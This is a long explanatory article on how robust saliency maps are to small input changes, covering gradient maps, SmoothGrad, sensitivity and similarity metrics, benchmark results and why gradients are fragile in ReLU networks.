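# How robust saliency maps are to small input changes, and when SmoothGrad's added noise makes them diverge

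## What is a saliency map, and what does it mean for one to be robust?

A saliency map is an array that scores how much each feature of an input, usually each pixel of an image, matters to one output of a model. It is usually displayed as a heatmap. Engineers use saliency maps to check whether a classifier that labels a photograph "dog" responds to the dog or to the grass behind it. Medical researchers hope to use them to find the features of a tissue sample that are associated with a good or bad prognosis. Two images that nobody could tell apart and that get the same label often have dissimilar maps, although both uses assume the maps would be similar.

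### The class score and its gradient

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers $x$, three per pixel for red, green and blue, and computes a score $S_c(x)$, called the class score or logit, for each class $c$. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A last step called softmax usually turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, but gradient-based saliency maps normally start from the logit. *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, by Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, explains that the gradient of a probability shrinks towards zero as the probability nears zero or one, so a map made from it would fade when the classifier is most certain.

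The gradient of the class score is the list of its derivatives with respect to every pixel value. If the derivative for one value is 0.5, raising that value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. The plain gradient map is this list laid out as an image:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Many people take the absolute value of the gradient before drawing the map. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that this gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They suggested this was because the gradient's sign can differ between images of the same kind of object. For example, it is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one.

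A derivative measures how the score responds to a tiny change to the current image, which is narrower than "importance". A feature can change the prediction substantially and still have a gradient near zero, because the score has levelled off around that image (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*).

Most of the networks discussed here use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0, z)$, so it is on when $z$ is positive and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches, the network computes only weighted sums, so the class score is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant, and its gradient stays the same. The space of images is therefore divided into regions, each with a fixed gradient. At the border between two regions, a unit switches and the gradient jumps, although the score remains continuous.

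A one-pixel example, $S(x) = \max(0, x) + \max(0, 3x - 3)$, shows how the gradient can jump while the score barely changes. At $x = 0.999$ the score is 0.999 and the gradient is 1. At $x = 1.001$ the score is 1.004 and the gradient is 4. Real networks behave similarly. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivatives for a single pixel along a short line between two images that look identical to a person. The network classified every image along the line correctly, but the derivatives changed markedly, even relative to the largest entry in the whole gradient.

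### Measuring a change

Calling a change to an image small, or a change to a saliency map large, requires a norm, which measures the size of the change. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute entry. The two can give very different sizes for the same change to an image. Adding 0.01 to every value of a 224-by-224 colour image is a change of 0.01 in L-infinity and about 3.9 in L2, while adding 0.5 to a single value is a change of 0.5 in both. A perturbation radius, the largest input change a robustness test allows, therefore means little unless the norm is stated.

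The Lipschitz constant of a function $\Phi$ is the smallest $L$ for which $\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(y)\| \le L\,\|x - y\|$ for every pair of inputs $x$ and $y$. If $\Phi$ maps an image to its saliency map, and changing the image by 0.1 changes the map by 0.6, then $L$ is at least 6. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue for a local version that considers only inputs near a given one, since nobody expects very different images to have similar maps.

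In the toy example above, the score has a Lipschitz constant of 4, but its gradient has no finite Lipschitz constant. Two points directly across the border from each other, each at distance $h$ from it, have gradients that differ by 3. The ratio of that difference to the distance between the points is $3/(2h)$, which grows without limit as $h$ shrinks. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) note the same problem for gradient maps of ReLU networks in general in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*.

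### Other ways to make a map

SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $n$ is the number of copies, and each $\varepsilon_i$ is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, added to every pixel value. As $n$ grows, the average converges to a fixed map, the exact smoothed gradient. Any finite $n$ leaves a random difference from that map, called the sampling noise, so a second run on the same image gives a slightly different map.

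VarGrad uses the same noisy copies of the input as SmoothGrad but takes the variance of their gradients at each pixel instead of the mean. GradCAM makes a coarse map by summing the feature maps of a late layer, each weighted by the spatial average of the class score's gradients with respect to that map. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the class score backward through the network in shares that depend on activations and weights.

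### Robust to what?

Explanation robustness is how little a saliency map changes when the input changes slightly and the predicted class stays the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested this on a photograph that a ResNet, a common deep image network, classified as a bull mastiff. They searched for the slightly altered version whose plain gradient map differed most from the original's, relative to the change in the pixels. The altered image looked the same to the eye, and the network gave it the same class with a probability of 0.7307 instead of 0.7308, yet the two maps were remarkably different. This worst-case search took too much computation to repeat over a whole set of images, so it shows that such pairs exist but not how common they are.

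Researchers don't use consistent terms for this property. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, surveyed the field's mathematical definitions and found that researchers may call the same property robustness, stability or even fidelity. "Robustness" can also refer to several properties that require quite different tests.

One of them is the robustness of the prediction, which an ordinary adversarial attack tests by trying to change the label with an invisible change to the image. A test of explanation robustness keeps the label fixed and measures how much the map changes. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of the model determines that of its explanations, so a robust model gives robust explanations "for free". But a stable label doesn't guarantee a stable map. Subhash and colleagues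 stress that an explanation can be more sensitive than the model behind it, as with the toy function, or less sensitive.

Stability under changed weights is different from the property defined above, but readers can easily confuse the two. Chakraborty, Dipto and colleagues (2026) report in *A Comparative Analysis of Explainable AI (XAI) Techniques*, published in *Entropy*, that GradCAM has "strong robustness", but they tested this by adding noise to the trained weights of two cat-and-dog classifiers and recomputing the maps. They compared the top tenth of pixels before and after with the Jaccard index, the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either. GradCAM averaged 0.64 on VGG16, a deep network, but only about 0.06 on a small network. LRP averaged about 0.08 on VGG16. Two random sets of a tenth of the pixels would score about 0.05, so the low scores are close to chance.

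The image never changed in that test. Chakraborty and colleagues add noise to images elsewhere in the article, but there they measure the classifier's performance, not how much the map changes. Their ranking is therefore not evidence about explanation robustness. A high score under weight noise is not clearly good either, because the noise produces a different network, and a map that did not depend on the network at all would score a perfect 1.

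Another kind of robustness is stability across training seeds. Networks that start from different random weights, and see the training images in a different order, can end up equally accurate but still differ internally. Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of a ResNet18 this way, with accuracies between 87.4 and 89.1 percent, and computed each network's plain gradient map for each image. They then divided the length of the average map by the length of the per-pixel standard deviation. The ratio averaged about 0.59, so the variation between networks was about 70 percent larger than what they had in common. For one image, of a golf ball, different networks' maps highlighted areas with almost no overlap. SmoothGrad maps also varied with the seed. This variation matters a great deal to someone who wants to learn about golf balls or tumours from the map, but less to someone auditing one particular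 network.

The last source of confusion is the method's own settings. SmoothGrad needs a choice of $\sigma$ and $n$, and a different choice gives a different map of the same image in the same network. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) shows how a setting can make a map misleading, using the example of integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual one. The reference is commonly all black, but black pixels in an X-ray can carry meaning, such as a fracture, and the method will then mark them as unimportant. Boggust and colleagues distinguish this dependence on settings from determinism, which is whether a second run gives the same map, and distinguish both from sensitivity to the input and to the model. A radiologist they interviewed cared about determinism and dependence on settings, fearing that small shifts in the highlighted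 area might sway a diagnosis.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, group several kinds of stability under the name "reliability". Their scores include one for small input noise and another for retraining seeds and successive versions of a model. They also offer an optional total, which makes methods easier to compare but doesn't by itself show which kind of change affected the map.

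### Does a good map have to stay still?

Robustness matters in practice because someone who has seen the map for one image will assume that it applies to images that look the same, and may act wrongly if it does not. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add that an explanation which stays roughly constant around a point can serve as an approximate substitute for the complicated model there. Small changes to an image can come from the noise that photographs and scans normally contain, or from an attacker. Subhash and colleagues cite the possibility of invisibly altering a medical image so that the label stays the same but the map points away from a malignant tumour.

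A serious objection to all this is that if the model's own sensitivity differs between two inputs, a faithful map should differ too. In the toy function, the gradient is 1 on one side of the border and 4 on the other, so a gradient map that showed the same value at both points would be wrong for at least one of them. Yeh and colleagues argue more generally that explanations may be sensitive by nature, either because the model is sensitive or because they measure its sensitivity, and that making them less sensitive could reduce their fidelity.

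A second difficulty is that a constant map, which is the same for every image, has the best possible stability but explains nothing. In a run on 184 images, *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports sensitivity scores, where lower means steadier, of exactly 0.00 for constant control maps and between 0.91 and 1.09 for three gradient-based methods.

Yeh and colleagues show that a restrained amount of smoothing can, under certain conditions, make a map both steadier and more faithful. Subhash and colleagues more cautiously propose maximising robustness subject to a constraint on faithfulness. A uniform limit on how fast the map may change would also keep it steady under small input changes that alter the prediction, which is when a user would most want it to change. Boggust and colleagues similarly ask that a map follow the model, so that a feature gains importance when changing it affects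 the output and not otherwise.

This still leaves room for disagreement, because "the model did not react" can mean that its output stayed the same or that its gradient did. In the mastiff example, the class stayed the same and its probability barely changed, but the gradient changed. If a map is meant to show the derivatives at each image, both maps may be right, and the instability belongs to the network. If it is meant to show what in the photograph made it a mastiff, it is hard to accept two very different maps for photographs that look the same to any viewer. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the choice depends on the purpose. For debugging, they find it reasonable to trace the output exactly back to the input, including any background noise the model uses. For understanding the thing the model was trained on, they would have the map show only what the model uses consistently across a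 neighbourhood of inputs, and they suggest that the map may then need to be more robust than the model itself.

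## How is the robustness of a saliency map measured?

Researchers measure a saliency map's robustness by changing the image slightly, computing the map again and comparing the two maps. Each step involves choices, such as how large the change may be and whether to rescale the maps before comparing them. For one pair of maps worked through below, different formulas called "Max-Sensitivity" give results from 0.60 to 17.0.

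### The procedure

A full test runs as follows:

1. Compute the saliency map of the image $x$ for its predicted class $c$.
2. Choose a change $\delta$ within the perturbation radius $r$ and add it to the image.
3. Check that the classifier still predicts $c$, and drop the changed image if it doesn't.
4. Compute the map of $x + \delta$, again for class $c$.
5. Normalize both maps so that they are on the same scale.
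6. Compute a distance or a similarity between them.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 with other changes, keep the largest or the average result, and then average over many images.

Software doesn't always include the class check. Captum, a library of explanation methods, has no such check in its sensitivity function. Quantus, a library of metrics for explanations, has one but leaves it off by default. Quantus' *Tutorial Handle Changes In Predictions* runs a test on 32 photographs with and without the check, using 20 noisy versions of each. Of the 20 photographs whose scores it displays, 8 lose their score when the check is on, because the noise changed the predicted class. Without the check, those 8 have unremarkable scores, so the results give no sign that the predictions were unstable. However, dropping such images leaves only those with the most secure predictions, and maps may be steadier on these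 than on others.

### Distance and ratio

The local Lipschitz estimate of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola is the largest ratio of change in the map to change in the image. Writing $M(x)$ for the map of $x$ for class $c$:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \frac{\|M(x') - M(x)\|_2}{\|x' - x\|_2}$$

Max-Sensitivity, from Yeh and colleagues, leaves out the division:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|M(x') - M(x)\|$$

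Avg-Sensitivity is the mean of the same distance over a sample of $N$ changed images:

$$\text{SENS}_{\text{avg}}(x, r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|M(x + \delta_i) - M(x)\|$$

Quantus credits Avg-Sensitivity to Yeh and colleagues, but their article defines only the maximum.

For example, a three-pixel image, $x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.80)$, might have the map $(4, 3, 0)$, while a slightly different image, $(0.53, 0.20, 0.76)$, has the map $(8, 0, 6)$. The image changed by $(0.03, 0, -0.04)$, which has an L2 norm of 0.05. The map changed by $(4, -3, 6)$, which has a norm of $\sqrt{61} \approx 7.81$. From this pair alone, Max-Sensitivity is 7.81 and the local Lipschitz estimate is $7.81 / 0.05 \approx 156$.

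Suppose the example has another neighbour, $(0.505, 0.20, 0.80)$, with the map $(4, 3, 1)$. The image changes by 0.005 and the map by 1, so the local Lipschitz estimate rises to $1/0.005 = 200$, while Max-Sensitivity stays at 7.81 and Avg-Sensitivity is about 4.4. The local Lipschitz estimate responds most to abrupt changes very close to the image, and Max-Sensitivity to large changes anywhere within the radius. Yeh and colleagues show that Max-Sensitivity cannot exceed $r$ times the local Lipschitz constant. In this example the limit is $0.05 \times 200 = 10$.

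They prefer the undivided form because it stays finite whenever the map's scores are bounded, even for ReLU networks. In the earlier one-pixel example, whose gradient jumps from 1 to 4 at $x = 1$, Max-Sensitivity at $x = 0.999$ is 0 for a radius of 0.0005 and 3 for any radius of 0.002 or more. The local Lipschitz estimate there is about 3,000 once the radius is large enough to reach $x = 1$. But Subhash and colleagues point out that a map can have bounded Max-Sensitivity without being continuous, whereas a limit on the ratio forces the two maps together as the two inputs approach each other.

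Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also define a version of the ratio that compares only real test examples that lie within the radius of each other. They used it on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, because its entries are categories and a tiny continuous change to a category means little. This version is much less useful for photographs, since two different photographs are rarely that close pixel by pixel.

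### Choices that change the score

Researchers who report Max-Sensitivity often alter the formula. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, gives it in the undivided form. Captum divides the distance by the norm of the original map, which turns it into a relative change. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of integrated gradients, scales both maps to an L2 norm of 1 and then divides by the size of the input change. That makes its "Max Sensitivity" a local Lipschitz estimate taken from random samples. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) also scales the maps to unit norm, as Yeh and colleagues do, but measures the difference by its largest single entry. For the maps $(4, 3, 0)$ and $(8, 0, 6)$, the results are:

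| Calculation | Score | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance between the raw maps | 7.81 | *DocXEval* |
| The same, divided by the original map's norm | 1.56 | Captum |
| L2 distance between unit-norm maps | 0.85 | Yeh and colleagues |
| Largest entry of the difference between unit-norm maps | 0.60 | *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* |
| L2 distance between unit-norm maps, divided by the input change | 17.0 | *FRInGe* |

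Captum's version also depends on which image comes first. The score is 0.78 when the first image is the one with the map $(8, 0, 6)$, whose norm is 10 instead of 5.

Another library, attribench, normalizes both maps and doesn't divide the distance between them by anything. The Quantus documentation lists a norm for the numerator and one for the denominator, but doesn't specify which quantity goes into the denominator, which could be the input change, the original map or the image itself. It also lists normalization as off in the function's signature but on in the description below it. Readers therefore need the exact code and settings behind a Quantus score to compare it with a score from elsewhere.

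When the input changes are random, dividing by their size matters less than it appears to in the table. If each of the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image gets independent uniform noise between $-r$ and $r$, the L2 norm of the noise is almost always within a fraction of a percent of $224r$. For the radius of 0.02 in *FRInGe*, the norm is about 4.5, and dividing every distance by that makes the scores smaller without changing the order of the methods. The division matters when a search can choose small changes as well as large ones, as with the two neighbours in the three-pixel example.

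#### Normalization

Raw gradients and GradCAM maps are on very different scales, and Subhash and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to compare the sensitivity of different methods. Unless the score is normalized for scale, multiplying all of a method's maps by 0.01 would divide its sensitivity score by 100.

The correction also removes information about the map's scale. If the map goes from $(4, 3, 0)$ to $(8, 6, 0)$, the raw distance is 5, but the distance between the unit-norm maps is 0. This is fine for someone who looks at heatmaps, because plotting software normally rescales each picture and the two would look the same. But someone who reads the gradient as a rate of change would miss that the rate doubled.

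Other ways of normalizing also have side effects. When software divides each map by its largest entry, a single pixel sets the scale of the whole map. If that pixel's score doubles, every other pixel's normalized score halves, even though its raw score hasn't changed. Taking absolute values first hides changes of sign, so a map that goes from $(1, -1, 0)$ to $(-1, 1, 0)$ counts as perfectly stable.

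A published score may not follow the normalization that its article describes. Yeh and colleagues state that they scale maps to unit norm, which means two maps can be at most 2 apart. But an appendix table gives 2.32 for the gradient multiplied by the image on an ordinarily trained MNIST digit classifier, so at least that table must use a different scaling.

#### The perturbation radius

A radius can only be interpreted if the scale of the pixels is known. A change of 0.02 is about 5 of the 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and about 2.5 levels if they run from $-1$ to 1. Many ImageNet classifiers take pixels standardized by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.225, and on that scale 0.02 is roughly one level.

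Yeh and colleagues allow each input value to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 25 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image and often visible as grain. Quantus has a default noise bound of 0.2. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, a 2025 paper on explaining image classifiers, lowers the bound to 0.02 for images scaled from $-1$ to 1, to make the test of small changes meaningful. A tenfold increase in the bound can turn noise that nobody sees into noise that changes the label.

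#### Random changes or a search

Max-Sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate are both defined by the worst change within the radius, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola approximate it with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose the next change to try. They allow 200 evaluations for most methods and 40 for the slowest. Yeh and colleagues draw 50 random changes and keep the largest result.

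A random sample can miss the worst case by a wide margin. Suppose a saliency map changes only when the image changes along one particular direction in the space of images. A search that finds this direction measures the full effect. A random change of the same L2 norm, spread over 150,528 values, typically has only about 1/388 of its length along that direction. A low score from random noise is therefore evidence of how the map responds to ordinary noise, such as a camera's, but only weak evidence of how it responds to an attack.

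The number of draws matters too, because a maximum can only rise as the sample grows. With 3 draws, the chance of including at least one of the 1 percent of input changes that move the map most is about 3 percent. It rises to about 39 percent with 50 draws and 87 percent with 200, the default in Quantus. Maxima from samples of different sizes are therefore not comparable, even if everything else matches. Avg-Sensitivity doesn't have this bias, but a rare input change that moves the map a lot barely affects it. Each draw requires computing a new map, so researchers often use very few.

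### Relative stability and astuteness

Relative stability uses proportional changes on both sides of the ratio:

$$\text{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{M(x') - M(x)}{M(x)} \right\|}{\max\left( \left\| \dfrac{x' - x}{x} \right\|,\ \epsilon \right)}$$

The inner divisions are entry by entry, the maximum covers nearby images with the same predicted class, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Other versions replace the change in the image with the change in the logits or in a hidden layer. They penalize a map for changing more than the model did, which partly answers the objection that a faithful map should change when the model does. However, proportional change can be very large for scores near zero. In the three-pixel example, the last pixel's score goes from 0 to 6, so its proportional change is infinite. Adding a small constant to the divisor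 makes the result finite, but then that one pixel, which had no importance in the original map, determines the overall result.

Astuteness is a probability. It is the share of nearby pairs of inputs whose maps differ by no more than $\lambda$ times the distance between the inputs:

$$A_{r,\lambda} = P\big( \|M(x) - M(x')\| \le \lambda \|x - x'\| \;\big|\; \|x - x'\| \le r \big)$$

Higher astuteness is better, unlike for the measures above. One extreme pair cannot dominate the result, but it can depend heavily on the choice of $\lambda$. The two neighbours in the three-pixel example have ratios of 156 and 200, so their astuteness is 0 at $\lambda = 150$, one half at $\lambda = 180$ and 1 at $\lambda = 210$. A newer variant, normalized astuteness, removes the need to choose $\lambda$ by hand.

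### Similarity scores

Instead of a distance, many studies report how similar the two maps are, usually on a scale where 1 means identical. Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that both maps have in common. Rank correlation sorts all the pixels by score and compares the two orders. For $n$ pixels without ties, Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

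where $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s ranks in the two maps. Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two norms. For $(4, 3, 0)$ and $(8, 0, 6)$, top-1 overlap is 1, top-2 overlap is 0.5, rank correlation is 0.5 and cosine similarity is 0.64.

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares the maps in small windows and averages the results. For a window with contents $a$ in one map and $b$ in the other, it is

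$$\text{SSIM}(a, b) = \frac{(2\mu_a \mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) uses it alongside Max-Sensitivity.

These scores can differ on which of two changes is worse. Suppose the original map is $(10, 9, 0)$. If it becomes $(9, 10, 0)$, top-1 overlap is 0 because the top pixel has changed, but cosine similarity is 0.99. If it becomes $(10, 0, 9)$, top-1 overlap is 1, but cosine similarity is 0.55. Two studies that each report only one of these scores could therefore rank the same two explanation methods in opposite orders.

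Top-k overlap penalizes small shifts heavily. For example, a map might highlight the edge of a door as a vertical line one pixel wide. If the line moves one pixel to the left, the overlap between the two sets of highlighted pixels is zero, the same as if it had moved to the other side of the picture. A person would still see the same door in both heatmaps. One remedy is to count a pixel as a match when the other map has a top pixel within a small window around it. This adds a setting, the window size, and almost any two maps agree if the window is wide enough.

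Cosine similarity has the opposite weakness, giving high scores to unrelated maps if they are smooth and have no negative values. Two maps filled with independent random numbers, half of them negative, have a cosine similarity near 0. If the numbers are uniform between 0 and 1, it is about 0.75. Blurring each of these maps by averaging every three-by-three block raises it to about 0.96. SSIM has a related problem, because any window that is blank in both maps scores 1, which raises the average for maps that are mostly blank.

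Max-Sensitivity has the same weakness as cosine similarity when the maps have unit norm, because the L2 distance between two such maps is $\sqrt{2(1 - \cos)}$. The unrelated random maps with values of both signs are about 1.41 apart, but the unrelated blurred maps are only 0.27 apart. Yeh and colleagues report an average Max-Sensitivity of 1.16 on ImageNet for the gradient multiplied by the image. If those maps had unit norm, this average would correspond to a cosine similarity of roughly 0.33 between the original map and the most different of its 50 neighbours.

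### A constant map scores perfectly

A method that returns the same map for every input has a Max-Sensitivity of 0, a local Lipschitz estimate of 0 and an astuteness of 1. If that map shows a bright blob in the middle, top-k overlap, rank correlation, cosine similarity and SSIM are also 1. Real methods can come close to this, for instance by spreading importance almost evenly over the image or by always favouring the centre.

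For this reason Yeh and colleagues pair sensitivity with infidelity, a measure of how well the map predicts what the model does when the input changes substantially. If $I$ is a random change to subtract from the image, infidelity is

$$\text{INFD}(x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[ \big( I^{\top} M(x) - (S_c(x) - S_c(x - I)) \big)^2 \Big]$$

The term $I^{\top} M(x)$ is the drop in the class score that the map predicts, and the term in the inner brackets is the actual drop. For a linear model, the plain gradient map predicts every drop exactly, so its infidelity is 0. A map of zeros is perfectly stable but scores badly on infidelity because it always predicts a drop of 0. Infidelity depends on the choice of $I$, so a map can be faithful for one kind of change, such as removing square patches, and unfaithful for another.

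### Scores for thirteen methods

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 explanation methods on eight pretrained image classifiers. Each method explained the classifier's predicted class for the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines. They took the absolute value of every map and rescaled it from 0 to 1. They computed Max-Sensitivity with Quantus, using 3 perturbations per image and a fixed random seed.

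Two of the classifiers serve as reference points. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which builds up its view of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and lets every patch exchange information with every other. AttnLRP is a form of LRP for transformers and does not apply to ResNet-50. Lower scores mean steadier maps:

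| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient map | 0.770 | 2.692 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.242 | 0.699 |
| VarGrad | 0.607 | 16.413 |
| GradCAM | 0.273 | 1.939 |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.926 |

All four methods that apply to both networks score worse on the transformer, ViT-B/16, than on ResNet-50. Their scores are worse by a factor of about 3 for SmoothGrad, 7 for GradCAM and 27 for VarGrad. The order of the methods also changes, so a ranking from one network is a poor guide to another. VarGrad scores better than the plain gradient map on ResNet-50 but far worse on ViT-B/16. GradCAM++, a variant of GradCAM that weights each location separately, has the best score on ResNet-50 (0.189) and the worst on ViT-B/16 (17.176).

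The most stable maps in the benchmark show that the constant-map problem occurs in practice. On ViT-B/16, attention rollout has the lowest score, 0.090. It traces how much each patch draws on the others across the layers, and Nishankar and colleagues describe its maps as nearly flat. Its brightest pixel fell inside the box around the object for 64 percent of images, against about 61 percent for a random pixel. RISE, which hides random parts of the image many times and averages the masks weighted by the class score, is second at 0.186, and SmoothGrad is third. These three methods also have the least concentrated maps on that network, so part of their stability may come from spreading importance widely.

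A faithfulness score could in principle show whether a stable map is also informative. The benchmark's main faithfulness score, faithfulness correlation, compares the total importance of randomly chosen pixels with the drop in the model's output when those pixels change. Its averages all lay between $-0.072$ and 0.085 and did not differ significantly between methods ($p = 0.57$). Nishankar and colleagues limit this finding to the settings they used, with 20 random subsets per image. At those settings, the score does not prevent the benchmark from rewarding an uninformative map.

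#### How far to trust the averages

The largest averages come from a few images with extreme scores. Nishankar and colleagues reran GradCAM and GradCAM++ on 100 images and recorded every score. On ViT-B/16, GradCAM++ had a mean of 18.1 but a median of 2.0, and its worst image scored 523. On one of the other transformers, a single image scored about 23,000 and raised the mean to 276, while the median was 0.71. They expect VarGrad's high averages to have the same cause, but the rerun did not include VarGrad, so the median behind its 16.413 average is unknown. If 999 images had scored 0.6, as on ResNet-50, one image at about 15,800 would produce that average.

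Plain GradCAM's mean score on ViT-B/16 changed even more, from 1.94 to 0.27 in the rerun. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the difference to the software and to the layer GradCAM takes its feature maps from. This sevenfold gap between two implementations of one method is wider than the gap between the plain gradient map and SmoothGrad on the same network. The lower score would make GradCAM steadier than both SmoothGrad and AttnLRP, whereas the higher one makes it less steady than either.

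The exact formula behind the scores is also uncertain, because the article gives neither the perturbation radius nor the denominator. Two maps of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1 can differ by at most 224 in L2 distance, because each of the 50,176 pixels can change by at most 1. Dividing by the norm of the original map cannot raise this limit, since a map rescaled to reach 1 has a norm of at least 1. The scores of 523 and 23,000 are far above it. Perhaps the maps were recomputed without rescaling, or the distance was divided by something very small. The absolute values therefore have no clear interpretation, and comparisons within one network are safer.

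Even those comparisons have limited statistical support. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the 11 methods that apply to every network and tested the ranks across the eight networks. The methods differed overall ($p < 0.001$ after correction for testing several metrics), but with so few networks, the follow-up test could distinguish the best-ranked method only from those more than 5.34 ranks behind it. That method, RISE, was significantly steadier than only two others, LIME (which fits a simple model to the effect of hiding image regions) and GradientSHAP (which averages gradients between the image and random reference images). SmoothGrad scored lower than the plain gradient map on all eight networks, so that result doesn't depend on the exact size of any average.

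## Why do plain gradient maps change so much under tiny perturbations?

A plain gradient map consists of slopes, and a function's slope can differ a lot between two nearby points even when its value is almost the same at both. Curvature measures how fast the slope changes as the input moves. If high curvature makes gradient maps fragile, networks with lower curvature should have steadier maps. Networks trained to have lower curvature do mostly have steadier maps, but their accuracy drops by anywhere from zero to about 30 percentage points.

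### Curvature in a smooth network

The Hessian of the class score, $H$, is the table of its second derivatives. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the derivative for pixel $i$ changes as pixel $j$ changes. For a small perturbation $\delta$, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, approximate the change in the gradient by

$$\nabla S_c(x + \delta) - \nabla S_c(x) \approx H\delta$$

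A linear score has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient map is the same for every image. For any other smooth score, the same perturbation changes the score itself by roughly

$$S_c(x + \delta) - S_c(x) \approx \nabla S_c(x)^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

If $\delta$ is perpendicular to the gradient, the first term is zero. The second term contains $\delta$ twice, so it shrinks with the square of the perturbation's size, while the change in the gradient shrinks only linearly. A small perturbation can therefore visibly change the map while barely changing the score.

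For a two-pixel image with the score $S = x_1 + 50x_2^2$, the gradient is $(1, 100x_2)$. At $(0, 0)$, the score is 0 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$, so the second pixel appears unimportant. At $(0, 0.01)$, the score is 0.005 and the gradient is $(1, 1)$, so the two pixels appear equally important. Also lowering the first pixel by 0.005 returns the score to exactly 0 but leaves the gradient at $(1, 1)$.

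The Hessian's largest eigenvalue in absolute value is the curvature in the most curved direction. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, show that, to first order, a perturbation within a given L2 radius changes the gradient by at most this value times the radius. In the example, the eigenvalue is 100, and a step of 0.01 changes the gradient by 1, which is the limit. A step in a less curved direction changes the gradient less, and moving the first pixel alone does not change it at all.

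#### Why many pixels make it worse

Ghorbani and colleagues also explain why images, with their many pixels, are especially vulnerable. They consider a model with a single unit, $S = g(w^{\top}x)$, where $g$ is a smooth curve. The relative change in each entry of its gradient is

$$\frac{w^{\top}\delta \; g''(w^{\top}x)}{g'(w^{\top}x)}$$

An attacker can make $w^{\top}\delta$ large by raising each pixel value by a small amount $\epsilon$ where its weight is positive and lowering it by $\epsilon$ where its weight is negative. Suppose $w$ has an L2 norm of 1, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the attacker's $w^{\top}\delta$ is about 3.9, while choosing the signs at random typically gives a magnitude of about 0.01. The attacker's value is larger because every small change adds to the sum. Ordinary adversarial attacks on the predicted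 class work for the same reason.

However, the single unit is too simple to explain fragile heatmaps. Its gradient is always a multiple of $w$, so a perturbation scales every entry by the same factor, and normalization removes the change. The perturbation that changes the gradient most also changes the score most.

Neither restriction holds with more units. Ghorbani and colleagues analyse a two-layer network whose hidden units have perpendicular weights. The perturbation that changes the gradient most follows the weights of one hidden unit, while the perturbation that changes the score most combines the weights of all of them. They also computed the angle between the two directions in a trained network for 1,000 small photographs, and concluded that the direction that changes a map most can be orthogonal to the one that changes the prediction most.

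### Region borders in a ReLU network

In a ReLU network the Hessian is zero everywhere except at the borders between regions, where it doesn't exist. The formula $H\delta$ therefore correctly predicts no change in the map while the image stays within one region. When the image crosses borders, the formula misses the change in the gradient, which is the sum of the jumps at those borders.

A simple example is $f(x) = |x|$, which a network can compute with two ReLUs as $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$. The score is 0.01 at both $x = -0.01$ and $x = 0.01$, but the gradient is $-1$ at the first point and 1 at the second. The gradient changes by 2 and the input by 0.02, a ratio of 100. For $-0.001$ and 0.001, the ratio is 1,000. The second derivative is zero at all four points, so its values there don't reveal the jump in the gradient.

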